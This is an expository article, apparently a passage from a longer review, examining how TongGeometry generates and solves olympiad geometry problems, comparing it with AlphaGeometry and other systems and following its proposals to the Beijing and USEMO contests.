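Most branches of the tree lead to figures that nobody would put in a contest. A figure with ten points allows about 800 possible constructions. If every node had that many, there would be about 330 trillion sequences of five constructions. Limiting each node to 20 plausible constructions would reduce the total to 3.2 million.

AlphaGeometry's random sampler has no such measure of plausibility, but Trinh and colleagues still found nearly 20 problems from JGEX, a collection of mostly moderate exercises and famous theorems, among their 100 million synthetic problems. They concluded that the data covered a fair amount of common knowledge but that the space of more sophisticated theorems was still much larger.

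TongGeometry instead uses 196 past olympiad problems to guide its search. ByteDance's team says it took a similar approach when it collected statistics on more than 20 years of geometry problems and ran its generator "on the trees". The team doesn't list these statistics, but they might include how often contest figures use an incentre or which construction tends to follow another.

The AlphaGeometry2 team describes TongGeometry differently, as relying on "human expertise and existing problem diagrams" to guide and filter its data. The team's own system starts from random diagrams instead, which it says removes the risk that test problems leak into the training data and lets the search find theorems unlike those people have thought of. The risk of leakage in TongGeometry depends on what it takes from the 196 problems. Whole diagrams used as starting points would reveal much more about individual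 problems than the frequencies of constructions, which would reveal almost nothing.

AlphaGeometry2 instead improves its training data with larger and more balanced examples. Its random diagrams are twice as large as AlphaGeometry's, its proofs have up to ten times as many steps, and half of its examples contain auxiliary points, up from 9%. This approach is reasonable for a solver with access to Google's computers, but a program that must also write contest problems is hard to build without some knowledge of what those problems look like.

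### Symmetry

TongGeometry's developers call symmetry "a quality highly prized in competitions", according to *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* article reprinted by Peking University. They mean symmetry in how the figure is described, so a symmetric problem can still use a triangle with three unequal sides.

In the nine-point example, swapping the names B and C also swaps E and F and leaves everything else unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues call the statement mirror-symmetric. They also give a version with rotational symmetry, which adds the circles through C, A and H and through A, B and H. In this version, N is the midpoint of three segments, each joining a corner of the triangle to the centre of the circle through H and the other two corners. Replacing A by B, B by C and C by A leaves the statement unchanged.

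These three circles have the same radius and are known as Johnson circles, after Roger Johnson, who published a theorem about them in 1916. Geometers already knew that a half-turn about N carries triangle ABC to the triangle formed by the circles' centres. TongGeometry therefore rediscovers some known results, as expected of a program that draws altitudes and circumcircles.

According to a caption in the *South China Morning Post* report, the search moves through the tree "while preserving symmetry". The program could do this by drawing each construction together with its mirror image. For instance, after adding the foot of the altitude from B, it would add the foot of the altitude from C.

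Trinh and colleagues see the lack of such a preference in AlphaGeometry's generator as an advantage because it lets the data cover a wider range of geometry. They are probably right about geometry as a whole. But the people who design contest figures do have this preference, so training on similar figures gives a solver more examples of what it will be tested on.

### Restarting from a promising figure

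Even a guided search rarely reaches any particular figure. If each step offered 20 equally likely constructions, a given sequence of five would come up on average once in 3.2 million attempts. TongGeometry therefore saves promising figures in a replay buffer, a store of earlier results, and can start new searches from them instead of from an empty canvas. Presumably it chooses them based on the facts the engine has found in them.

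Zhang and colleagues' example is the mixtilinear incircle, which touches two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, and also touches the circle through A, B and C from inside. The US coach Chen (2015), in *the mixtilinear incircle*, called it "one of the richest configurations I have seen". (Zhang and colleagues dropped the "one of".)

A right-angled triangle with A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 3) has its incentre I at (1, 1). Its circumcircle has centre (2, 1.5) and radius 2.5. The mixtilinear incircle has centre (2, 2) and radius 2, so it touches AB at (2, 0) and AC at (0, 2). I is halfway between these two points. The same is true in every triangle, and the case with AB = AC was a problem at the 1978 IMO.

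A program can find the important points without drawing the mixtilinear incircle. Zhang and colleagues' figure starts with the incentre I and the centres of the circles through A, I, C and through A, I, B. These centres are also the midpoints of the circumcircle's arcs AC and AB, here (−0.5, 1.5) and (2, −1). The line through I perpendicular to AI meets sides AC and AB at (0, 2) and (2, 0), where the mixtilinear incircle touches them. The lines joining each of these contact points to the arc midpoint on its side cross at T = (2, 4), where the mixtilinear incircle touches the circumcircle.

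Adding the line TI to this figure gives another contest problem. The line meets the circumcircle again at (0.5, −0.5), the midpoint of the arc BC that contains A. According to Chen, a 2002 Iranian problem asked for a proof of this. A search from the replay buffer can add TI immediately, while a search from an empty canvas would first have to redraw the rest of the figure.

People work in much the same way. Chen gave the figure to a class and asked the students to find as many coincidences as they could. Chen had already found one property while preparing the lesson, and a student found another that Chen hadn't known.

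Restarting reduces variety. Figures built from the same saved figure share most of their points, so a generator that uses the buffer heavily will produce many similar ones.

In press reports, Yang and China Daily claim that TongGeometry also uses an innovative "normalised representation" that shrinks the search space by several orders of magnitude and prevents the number of paths from exploding.

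### What the counts measure

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours. It produced:

- 143,379,886 unique paths,
- 70,703,508 unique configurations, each a pair of context and auxiliaries,
- 6,688,310,403 problems, of which 4,096,680,574, or 61%, are symmetric.

There are about two paths for every configuration, presumably because a program can often draw the same figure in more than one order, for example by starting with either of two altitudes. Duan and colleagues write that TongGeometry generated over 100 million configurations, which fits the number of paths but not the number of configurations.

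The 6.7 billion problems average about 95 goals per configuration, so the total overstates the variety. In the nine-point example, the midpoint fact implies that A, N and Oₐ lie on one line and that AN and NOₐ are equal. It also implies that AN and AOₐ make the same angle with AB, the same angle with AC and the same angle with AD. All of these goals have the same context and use the same auxiliary point, O. A program can list them as separate facts, but they follow immediately once a contestant has proved the midpoint fact. It isn't clear how many such restatements TongGeometry's count includes.

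The number of configurations is a better measure of variety, although two of them may differ by a single point. It is also the more useful number for comparing the run with AlphaGeometry's:

| | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 10,368 cores | 100,000 workers |
| Running time | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Total computation | 7.5 million core-hours | 7.2 million worker-hours |
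| Problems with auxiliary constructions | 6.7 billion | 9 million |
| Pairs of context and auxiliaries | 70.7 million | at most 9 million |

If one of AlphaGeometry's workers corresponds to one core, the two runs used nearly the same amount of computation, so Zhang and colleagues are justified in saying that they worked within the same budget. TongGeometry produced about 740 times as many problems as AlphaGeometry. It produced nearly eight times as many configurations, and possibly more, since some of AlphaGeometry's 9 million theorems may share a configuration. Even the smaller gain is large for the same computation, and the guidance, the replay buffer and the different engine may all have contributed to it.

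Seed-Geometry's results are another reason to count configurations. ByteDance's team rewrote the engine in C++, which made it about 100 times as fast as TongGeometry's Python version. The search as a whole became eight times as efficient and found more than 230 million unique problems in a little over a week. The team trained its language model on pairs of context and auxiliaries, without the goals. If the 230 million are such pairs, Seed-Geometry found more of them than TongGeometry did, even though TongGeometry's count of problems is much larger, at 6.7 billion.

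A comparison across engines can't be exact, because whether a theorem needs an auxiliary construction depends on the engine's rules. The 6.7 billion may include theorems for which TongGeometry adds an angle bisector but AlphaGeometry's algebra would need no extra line. Other theorems can need an auxiliary construction in AlphaGeometry but not in TongGeometry, since TongGeometry's engine solves more of the benchmark problems without added points.

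## How two language models choose the missing constructions

TongGeometry's generated problems also serve as training data, because each one includes a figure with missing constructions and the constructions that complete it. Zhang and colleagues used these problems to fine-tune, or further train, two existing language models. The policy model suggests the next auxiliary construction, and the value model estimates how many steps remain in the solution.

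Both models apparently started from DeepSeek-Coder, a family of language models for program code that the preprint cites at this point. A results table in *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists TongGeometry's model at 1.3 billion parameters, about nine times the size of AlphaGeometry's.

### What the models learn from

Zhang and colleagues don't give the format of their training examples. In the simplest arrangement that fits their description, a problem with three auxiliaries U, V and W yields three examples for each model:

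| Figure so far | Policy model should answer | Value model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| context | U | 3 |
| context, U | V | 2 |
| context, U, V | W | 1 |

The preprint's term for the value model's training is "process-based reward learning", meaning that every step is scored, not just the final result. Scoring each step usually takes people a lot of work, but here it can be done automatically, because a construction's place in the recorded sequence shows how many are still to come.

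The marks are imperfect because a problem can have more than one good construction. In Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, TongGeometry added Z, the reflection of A in the incentre I. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved the same problem with a different point, the foot of the perpendicular from A to line BI. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) also reports that its geometry system often uses different constructions from AlphaGeometry's, and sometimes fewer. A recorded count of three steps therefore means only that one known proof needs three more constructions, and a shorter proof may exist.

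Another difficulty is that backward tracing drops unused objects, so a value model trained only on the resulting problems would have no examples of figures with useless points, even though most figures in a real search have them. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they added such examples.

According to *Seed-Prover*, leaving the goals out of Seed-Geometry's training examples made both training and solving more manageable. One reason may be that, when goals are included, the same auxiliary constructions are repeated with dozens of different goals. But a model that isn't given the goal can only suggest points that are generally useful in the figure.

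### One attempt at a problem

Zhang and colleagues don't set out their solving procedure step by step either, but *Seed-Prover* does so for Seed-Geometry. With the value model added, an attempt by TongGeometry would go roughly like this:

1. The engine derives everything it can from the given figure. If the goal is among the results, the attempt ends without either language model.
2. Otherwise, the policy model suggests several possible constructions.
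3. The engine runs again on each enlarged figure, and the attempt ends if any of them yields the goal.
4. If none does, the program scores the enlarged figures with the help of the value model, keeps the most promising and returns to step 2.
5. The program gives up when it reaches a limit on steps or time.

The 2024 problem took only one round because the engine could finish the proof once the policy model had suggested Z. A wrong suggestion can't produce a wrong proof, because the engine still has to derive the goal.

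The search is necessary because the first suggestion is usually not good enough. The AlphaGeometry2 team tested its models on 26 IMO problems that need auxiliary constructions. Without a search tree, the models solved two problems using only the most probable output and nine using 32 varied outputs per problem. ByteDance's team found that having its model write the whole sequence of constructions at once worked much worse than adding them one at a time.

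AlphaGeometry2 gives its language model the problem statement and three lists of facts: those the engine has derived, the further ones that would follow if the goal were true, and those that hold numerically in the drawing. A point that connects facts in the first list to facts in the second would be natural to add. The TongGeometry preprint doesn't describe any such lists.

### Why probability is a weak guide

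A language model assigns a probability to each construction it suggests. Many provers, including AlphaGeometry and Seed-Geometry, rank partial solutions by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities along each path, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute this practice to the lack of a direct way to measure how useful a step is.

Suppose one path adds two ordinary midpoints, each with probability 0.3, and another adds an odd reflection with probability 0.02 and then an obvious intersection with probability 0.9. The first path scores 0.09 and the second 0.018, so the first ranks higher even if it doesn't lead to a proof and the second needs only one more line. The score measures how expected the steps so far were, and only indirectly how much work is left. Ranking by a good estimate of the remaining steps would put the second path first.

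Best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring figure at any depth, is also biased toward shallow paths, because every extra step multiplies the score by a number below one. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and contrasts such scores with an estimate that depends on what remains to be proved. Beam search, the method in AlphaGeometry and Seed-Geometry, avoids this bias because it compares paths of the same length. It can still discard the odd reflection before trying the intersection that would follow it.

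### From Go to theorem proving

Zhang and colleagues call their method "actor-critic style inference". The actor proposes actions and the critic evaluates where they lead. Programs for the board game Go made this idea famous. In those programs, a policy network suggests moves and a value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

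AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines the two in one formula. For each move *a* it computes

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)),

and explores the move with the highest total. *Q*(*a*) is the average value estimate of the positions reached through *a*, *P*(*a*) is the policy's probability, *N*(*a*) counts how often the search has tried *a*, *N* is the number of tries for all moves together, and *c* is a constant.

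With *c* = 1 and *N* = 100, a move with probability 0.5, 80 tries and an average value of 0.4 scores about 0.46. A second move with probability 0.05, one try and a value of 0.3 scores 0.55, so the program tries it again. If its average value is still 0.3 after three tries in total, its score falls to about 0.43 and the search returns to the first move. The policy therefore matters most at the start, and the value estimates matter more as the number of tries grows.

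Lample and colleagues at Meta adapted this search to general-purpose proof languages such as Lean. A step in such a proof can split one goal into several subgoals that must all be proved, so their program multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of being proved. Two subgoals with chances of 0.8 and 0.5 give their parent goal a value of 0.4.

Without the critic, their prover went from proving 57.4% of held-out theorems from the Metamath library to 52.2%, and from 78.1% of a set of mathematical identities to 65.6%. They also trained a cruder critic to output zero for every goal that the search had not yet proved. With this critic, the prover proved only 63.1% of the identities, less than with no critic.

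Adding a point to a figure never makes a provable fact unprovable, whereas a step in Lean can replace a provable goal with an unprovable one, just as a bad move can lose a game. TongGeometry's search therefore can't reach a lost position, but useless points can waste time by enlarging the figure and slowing the engine. An estimate of the distance to a solution suits this search better than an estimate of winning or losing. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they combine that estimate with the policy's probabilities, or whether they use a formula like AlphaZero's.

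### What the value model adds

To measure the value model's contribution, Zhang and colleagues ran TongGeometry with and without it on two sets of problems. IMO-AG-30 contains the 30 past IMO problems used to test AlphaGeometry. Zhang and colleagues assembled the other set, MO-TG-225, from 225 problems in various olympiads. Adding the value model to the policy model raised the number of problems solved from 28 to 30 on IMO-AG-30 and from 177 to 183 on MO-TG-225.

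The preprint gives these improvements as 7.1% and 3.4%, which are relative gains of 2 problems over 28 and 6 over 177. The share of problems solved rose by 6.7 percentage points on the first set and 2.7 on the second. The policy model added far more, raising the number of problems solved from the engine's 18 to 28 on the first set and from 101 to 177 on the second.

The larger percentage comes from two problems, IMO 2000 Problem 6 and IMO 2008 Problem 6. Zhang and colleagues call them the hardest in the set and say the value model was instrumental in solving them. They report one result per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. The gain on the larger set is also small, at six problems out of 225.

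ByteDance's team got the opposite result. It also trained a value model for Seed-Geometry but dropped it because large errors in the model's estimates could harm the results of an extensive search. Seed-Geometry solved both of these IMO problems without a value model.

The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues tested on a single graphics card with a limit of 90 minutes per problem, and they present the value model as a way to get the last bit of performance from limited hardware. A small search can keep only a few candidates, so it matters which ones it keeps. A much larger search can keep the right figure even if it ranks low. It also gives the value model more chances to make large errors, and figures whose distance the model underestimates will fill the top of the list.

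### IMO 2008 Problem 6

IMO 2000 Problem 6 involves two triangles drawn from a given triangle. One joins the feet of the altitudes, and the other joins the points where the incircle touches the sides. Each side of the first triangle is reflected in the matching side of the second, and the task is to prove that the three reflected lines form a triangle whose vertices lie on the incircle.

The 2008 problem, with its letters changed, concerns a convex quadrilateral ABCD in which AB and AD have different lengths. A circle ω outside the quadrilateral touches the extensions of AB beyond B, AD beyond D, and BC and DC beyond C. The diagonal BD cuts the quadrilateral into triangles ABD and BCD, each with its own incircle. Two lines touch both incircles without passing between them. The task is to prove that these external tangents meet on ω.

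A standard proof by hand begins with the fact that the two tangents from a point to a circle are equally long, which gives AB + BC = AD + DC. If the incircles of ABD and BCD touch BD at P and Q, it follows that BP = DQ.

The proof then adds three points. P′ is opposite P on the first incircle, Q′ is opposite Q on the second, and T is the point of ω nearest to the line BD. Enlarging the first incircle from A until it coincides with ω carries P′ to T. A smaller enlargement from A turns the same incircle into the circle that touches BD from the other side, and carries P′ to the point where that circle touches BD, which is Q because BP = DQ. So A, P′, Q and T lie on one line. A similar argument from C, with a half-turn added to reach ω, puts C, Q′, P and T on another line.

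T is therefore the point where P′Q and PQ′ cross. The diameters P′P and QQ′ are parallel and point in the same direction, so a scaling from T that carries one to the other also carries the first incircle to the second. The external tangents of two circles meet at the centre of this scaling, so they meet at T, which is on ω.

None of the three added points is much use alone. After adding P′, a program still can't prove the goal, and a score based on probability doesn't reflect that the figure is closer to a proof. A value model's score could reflect that progress. Whether this happened is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't print TongGeometry's proof of either problem.

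Other programs have found shorter constructions. Duan and colleagues give a proof with two added points, both feet of perpendiculars. One is the foot from the centre of ω to the line through B and the centre of one of the incircles. The other is the foot from B to the line joining the centre of ω to the corner opposite BD in that incircle's triangle. Both feet and two of ω's contact points lie on the circle whose diameter joins B to the centre of ω, and the engine gets equal angles from this circle. Zhu and colleagues also report a solution with two points and describe it as simpler than those based on AlphaGeometry.

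Duan and colleagues' program uses no language model. It searches the drawing for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle, and picks randomly among the points it finds, along with some purely random constructions. This simple substitute for learned judgement shows that the problem doesn't strictly require a value model.

### Long chains of constructions

Zhang and colleagues report that TongGeometry fails on problems that need several new points, because its models are poor at constructing a series of related objects. They suggest this is because examples in the training data become exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows.

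This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If each additional auxiliary construction made examples ten times rarer, a collection of 6.7 billion problems would still include hundreds of thousands with five. And the developers could show the models these examples more often. The search is also exponentially less likely to find longer chains. If it keeps the right construction 80% of the time in each round, it keeps a chain of two 64% of the time and a chain of six only 26% of the time, even if the models are equally good at every step.

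Of the later systems, Seed-Geometry shortens the chains by packing common sequences into single commands, one of which produces the point in the 2008 problem, where the external tangents of two circles meet. AlphaGeometry2 lets its model add several points at each node of the search tree, so a shallow tree can reach a large construction. Its best single tree was still only four levels deep, and its developers say that two IMO problems it failed to solve would need more auxiliary constructions and longer proofs.

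AlphaGeometry2's most elaborate success is its solution to a problem from the 2009 IMO shortlist. In a triangle ABC with incentre I, the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle, and the task is to prove that ABC is also equilateral. The solution adds 13 points, nine of them centres of circles through three points of the figure. Each of the 13 can be drawn from the original figure without any of the others. The result is impressive as a search, but it gives little evidence of how the system handles constructions in which each point depends on the last.

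*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach with InternGeometry, a general language model that can consult a geometry engine up to 200 times in one attempt. The model proposes intermediate claims as well as constructions, and the engine's answer to each claim gives it evidence about the figure before the proof is complete. A summary of earlier results keeps the long history of these exchanges manageable.

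When Zhao and colleagues removed the intermediate claims, the number of IMO problems solved fell from 44 to 35 out of 50. For the same total number of steps, longer attempts helped more than a larger number of short ones. InternGeometry solved IMO 2018 Problem 6, which AlphaGeometry2 had not. It placed a point T on a diagonal of a quadrilateral, found another point as the intersection of two circles, and reflected T in all four sides. The reflections can't be drawn until T exists, so these steps include a short chain of dependent constructions.

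## From generated problems to real competitions

TongGeometry generated 6.7 billion problems, and its developers submitted ten of them to competitions. Automatic rubrics, which are scoring rules that a program can apply, eliminated most of the problems. Two strong students then examined the rest. Xingjian Liang had won a gold medal at the 2023 IMO, and Jingyu Xie had attended the Winter Camp, the Chinese national olympiad from which candidates for the country's IMO team are later chosen.

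Patrik Bak, who built GeoGen, advised the developers on the rubrics. Unlike GeoGen's problems, all of TongGeometry's come with proofs, and the rubrics use proof length as a sign of difficulty.

### Harder to prove than to state

The developers consider a problem good if it is much harder to prove than to state. This can be read as requiring a figure with few constructions and a proof with many steps. The standard excludes facts that are obvious from the drawing, as well as long constructions that lead to shallow results. It probably also favours surprising problems, because a conclusion that takes a long argument to reach is hard to predict from a short statement.

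There is some evidence that theorems with longer proofs tend to be harder. *Comparing human perception, computer-algebra, and generative AI approaches for ranking elementary geometry* (Kovács, Recio and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of proofs of well-known classroom theorems with how hard eleven 18-year-old students in Szeged, Hungary, thought the theorems were. Java Geometry Expert, a deductive database program, produced the proofs, and the study measured the size of each as a network of facts and links. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

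Only seven theorems in their table have both a proof size and a difficulty rating, and the 0.84 comes from those seven. The Euler line, which passes through a triangle's circumcentre, centroid and orthocentre, has both the largest proof (120) and the highest difficulty rating (5.4). The two measures don't always agree for theorems with small proofs. The intercept theorem, about parallel lines that cut two other lines in proportion, has a smaller proof than Thales' theorem on the angle in a semicircle (8 against 13), but the students rated it harder (3.4 against 2.1). So proof size can separate introductory theorems from advanced ones, but this is thin evidence that it can rank olympiad problems, which are all hard.

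Proof length also depends on the prover and on small choices in the construction. Defining the added point differently lengthened TongGeometry's proof of the 2024 IMO problem from 33 lines to 46. A contestant who knows the right lemma can cite it instead of writing out many such lines.

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not fully capture what people like in a problem. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate the interest and difficulty of problems from two American school contests and handwritten variants of them. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings. For the reasoning language models they tested, the figure was 90% or more, so a contest that used such a model to judge interest would mostly get a second measure of difficulty. Olympiad setters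 may differ from these raters, but there is no obvious reason they would care less about the distinction between interest and difficulty.

Quaresma and Graziani (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, argue that a program can at best use heuristics to separate interesting theorems from uninteresting ones, and that the field needs to survey experts about what makes a geometric theorem interesting. TongGeometry's developers combined heuristic rubrics with the opinions of two experts. This is a sensible way to choose ten problems, but it doesn't show whether the rubrics work without the experts.

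### The problem that Beijing set

The developers sent four problems to the Beijing contest of the 2024 National High School Mathematics League, and the organisers used one of them. According to the exam paper's heading, it appeared in the second test of the preliminary round. Contestants had from 9:40 to 12:30 to solve an inequality, TongGeometry's problem, a question about assigning home and away matches, and a number theory problem. TongGeometry's was the only geometry problem, according to the article that Peking University reprinted. It was worth 40 of the 180 points.

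Here is the problem in translation. Let AD, BE and CF be the altitudes of an acute triangle ABC. The line through F parallel to AC meets the line BC at G. The circle through C, F and G has centre O and meets the line AC again at P. The line through P parallel to DE meets the line AD at Q. Prove that OD = OQ.

One proof adds a single point, T, where the lines DF and PQ cross. Write α for the triangle's angle at A.

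1. The altitude AD bisects the angle EDF, and each half is 90° − α. (This is a standard fact about the feet of altitudes.) PQ is parallel to DE, so PQ and DF make the same angle with AD. The triangle TDQ therefore has an angle of 90° − α at both D and Q, which makes TD equal to TQ and leaves 2α for the angle at T.
2. The triangle AFC has a right angle at F, so the angle FCA is 90° − α. P lies on CA, so the angle FCP is also 90° − α. The angle FOP at the centre of the circle is twice that, 180° − 2α.
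3. The angles at T and O add up to 180°, so T, F, O and P lie on a second circle. OF and OP are equal because both are radii of the first circle. Equal chords subtend equal angles, so TO bisects the angle at T.
4. In the isosceles triangle TDQ, the bisector of the angle at T is also the perpendicular bisector of DQ. O lies on it, so OD = OQ.

The argument is written for AB < AC. If AB > AC, T falls between D and F, and the angles in step 3 are equal instead of adding up to 180°. Full angles cover both positions. If AB = AC, T and F are the same point, and step 3 needs a separate check.

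The result holds for the triangle with A = (0, 3), B = (−1, 0) and C = (2, 0). The foot D is (0, 0) and F is (−0.7, 0.9), so the parallel to AC through F meets BC at G = (−0.1, 0). The centre O is (0.95, 1.35), and P is roughly (0.108, 2.838). The line DE has slope 9/7, and its parallel through P meets AD at Q = (0, 2.7). O is at half the height of Q, so it is equally far from D and Q, about 1.65 from each. T is (−1.05, 1.35), level with O.

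Coordinates also settle the general case. With A = (0, *a*), B = (−*b*, 0) and C = (*c*, 0), the height of Q is *a*(*b* + *c*)²/(*a*² + *b*²), and O is at half that height. A contestant comfortable with algebra can do this without thinking of T. The developers' rubrics measure a proof in the engine's own rules, which don't include coordinates, so they don't account for easy coordinate solutions.

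The organisers changed little except the letters. The submitted version swaps A and C and names each new point in alphabetical order. Both versions name the orthocentre, which the problem never uses.

### The three that Beijing left out

One of the unsuccessful proposals was the known lemma that the nine-point centre N is the midpoint of AOₐ. Many olympiad contestants already know that N is halfway between the orthocentre and the circumcentre, so they would have little left to prove. By the developers' standard, the lemma still looks like a better problem than the one Beijing set, because its statement is a little shorter and its proof by hand is longer. A rubric can only account for this familiarity if it includes a list of what contestants know. The human examiners had that knowledge but still let the lemma through, perhaps because an old fact can suit an early round.

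Another proposal is hard to state. It starts with the bisector of the angle at C and the foot of the perpendicular from A to BC. It then reflects A in that foot, reflects the result in C, and draws a circle through A, C and the new point. More steps follow, including another perpendicular and another reflection, and the goal is to prove that two lines are parallel. A generator can easily add reflections, but a contestant has to draw each one and work out why it is there.

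### What a place on the USEMO shortlist meant

The other six problems went to the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), which Evan Chen directs. According to its web page, the contest is open to all US middle and high school students and aims to be roughly as hard as the IMO. It runs largely on an honour system and is separate from the USAMO, the Mathematical Association of America's olympiad.

Chen shortlisted the fourth and fifth of the six. Chen, writing as vEnhance (2020), had explained how the selection works in *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes*. The organisers collect proposals into a packet, ideally of about 20 problems. Ten to 25 volunteers try the problems over several weeks and give each one separate ratings for difficulty and quality. The organisers use these ratings and the volunteers' comments to draft a paper of six problems, which a new group of volunteers tests.

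Before the reviewers assessed the two problems, Chen told the TongGeometry team that the problems would go on the shortlist and that the team would hear more in about two months. A place on the shortlist therefore meant that an experienced olympiad coach thought the problems worth the reviewers' time, not that the reviewers liked them.

According to the reply, Chen had edited the statements of the fourth, fifth and sixth proposals "a lot". Both shortlisted problems are among these three, so a person wrote at least some of their wording. Chen left out the sixth because the shortlist already had many geometry problems of similar difficulty, and returned the unused proposals to the team.

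### A shortlisted problem

The fifth proposal starts with a scalene triangle ABC and two parallelograms, ABCD and ACBE. Two circles, centred at D and E, pass through A. A line through A meets the circle centred at D again at P and the circle centred at E again at Q. P′ is the reflection of P in C, Q′ is the reflection of Q in B, and lines DC and EB meet at F. What relation between lines PQ and AF makes D, E, Q′ and P′ lie on one circle?

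The parallelograms make A, B and C the midpoints of the sides of the larger triangle DEF. A half-turn about C therefore carries D to F and P to P′, so FP′ has the same length as DP, which is a radius and so equals DA. Similarly, a half-turn about B gives FQ′ = EA. The two circles are images of each other under a half-turn about A, so A is the midpoint of PQ, and therefore F is the midpoint of P′Q′. DE and P′Q′ thus have equal length, and their midpoints are A and F.

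If all four endpoints lie on one circle, these segments are equal chords, and they must be mirror images in the perpendicular bisector of AF. P′ is therefore the mirror image of either D or E. PQ is perpendicular to AF if P′ is the image of E, and is the line AF itself if P′ is the image of D. Conversely, both lines put the four points on the same circle, with P′ and Q′ exchanged between the two cases.

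For the triangle used in the Beijing check, D is (3, 3), E is (−3, 3) and F is (1, −3). Both choices of line give the circle with centre (0, −1/12) and radius about 4.30. The sides must also have different lengths, because if AB = AC, the line AF is tangent to the two circles at A and doesn't meet them again.

This problem is more attractive than its statement suggests, because most of the figure becomes simple once one notices the large triangle. Somebody probably turned it into a question by hand, since TongGeometry's problems consist of a figure and a fact to prove. The question form is a drawback in a contest because there are two answers, and graders have to decide how to mark a student who finds only one.

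### The final USEMO paper

Neither shortlisted problem appeared in the contest. The published contest paper (USEMO, 2024) has two geometry problems, numbers 3 and 5. Problem 3 is about a triangle ABC with incentre I and two points P and Q on its circumcircle, with angles API and AQI both equal to 45°. Problem 5 is about the points where the incircle touches the sides, and a pair of tangent circles.

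The difference in wording is not quite conclusive, because heavy editing can disguise a problem and TongGeometry's fourth proposal also uses an incentre. MathDB's *2024 USEMO*, a secondary listing, credits Problem 3 to Matsvei Zorka and Problem 5 to Kornpholkrit Weraarchakul, neither of whom is on TongGeometry's team.

Only the Beijing problem appeared in a contest, but in the published abstract Zhang and colleagues count three problems as "selected for regional mathematical olympiads" and write that they appeared in a Chinese exam and an American olympiad.

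The two rejections are weak evidence against TongGeometry's problems. Chen told the team that about half the shortlist was already geometry, most of it hard. Suppose the shortlist had 24 problems, 12 of them geometry, and the paper had room for two geometry problems. A random draw from those 12 would leave out both of TongGeometry's problems about two times in three.

Peking University's CoRe Lab sponsored the 2024 contest, according to USEMO's website. One of the two institutions behind TongGeometry therefore had a tie to the contest judging the program's problems. Neither problem appeared on the contest's final paper, so there is little sign that the tie helped.

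USEMO's needs also conflict with the developers' idea of a good problem. In its guidelines for authors, USEMO reports that it is almost always short of easy problems, and of algebra and number theory. Problems with short solutions that are easy to grade are more likely to be accepted, because grading is a bottleneck. A geometry program that looks for long proofs therefore produces the kind of problem the contest already has.

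Reviewers also rate a problem's quality separately from its difficulty. In the scoring system that vEnhance describes, a problem gets 0 points for each "Acceptable" and 1 for each "Nice". The ratings are only a guide, and the organisers give more weight to the reviewers' comments. They also have to balance the exam as a whole, which no score for a single problem can account for, so they may pass over an attractive problem because a similar one is already there.

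The developers' preference for symmetry is a little better supported. Both of USEMO's geometry problems stay the same when B and C are swapped along with the matching points, and so does the shortlisted problem with the parallelograms. The Beijing problem has no such symmetry, yet it is the only one of the ten that contestants had to solve. It seems reasonable for a search to favor symmetric problems, but not to exclude all others.

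### AlphaGeometry's attempt at the ten problems

AlphaGeometry solved three of the ten proposals, according to the article that Peking University reprinted. AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems, so these ten were difficult for it. But the test is badly skewed as a comparison of the two programs.

In the comparison with AlphaGeometry on problems TongGeometry had generated, TongGeometry was guaranteed a perfect score because its search only keeps theorems that its engine has proved. Suppose two programs can each prove 60 out of 100 theorems, with 36 in common. If the test uses only the first program's 60, the first program solves all of them and the second solves 60%. Using the second program's 60 would reverse the result, although the two programs are equally strong.

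Choosing the hardest-looking problems widens the gap, because a long proof is a much bigger obstacle to a program that must find it from the problem statement alone than to one that found the theorem while drawing figures. TongGeometry's language models also trained on problems from the same search, possibly including these ten.

Competition problems can also be hard to translate into a form a prover can use. AlphaGeometry's input language can't express every figure, and the parallelogram problem asks for a condition instead of stating a fact, so somebody would have to supply that condition before a prover could start. A failure on a problem like this could come from the translation or the search.

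The result is more useful to a contest organiser than to someone comparing provers. A strong solver of the time could not solve most of the ten problems. This is a better sign of difficulty than proof length alone, because the solver used different rules and a different search from TongGeometry. A fair comparison between the two programs would require problems that people wrote without either program in mind.

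### Use in teaching

TongGeometry's developers, Zhang and colleagues, compare it to a geometry coach and report that they have deployed a preliminary system based on it. They think this practical application could open up possibilities for mathematical research and education.

Generated problems are in some ways easier to use in teaching than in contests, because an exercise doesn't have to be new. The nine-point lemma, for example, would be a good exercise. The auxiliary construction could serve as a hint for a student who is stuck, and the rest of the proof as a worked solution. Having proofs also spares teachers from checking the problems for contradictory information and missing answers. Mishra and colleagues had to do this by hand when they had three language models write 90 contest-style problems, before showing the problems to people.

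A coach also has to pick the right problem for a particular student. The evidence on proof size is more relevant here than it was for olympiads, because Kovács and colleagues worked with classroom theorems. They also tried the length of ChatGPT's written proofs as a measure of difficulty. Its correlation with the human ratings was −0.07, rising to 0.50 when they gave ChatGPT more precise statements of the theorems. They conclude that a chatbot can give a first estimate of difficulty, but that an algorithm that people can inspect should check it. TongGeometry's numbered proofs would allow such a check, provided the student has learned the rules behind each step.

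## Results on two benchmarks against AlphaGeometry

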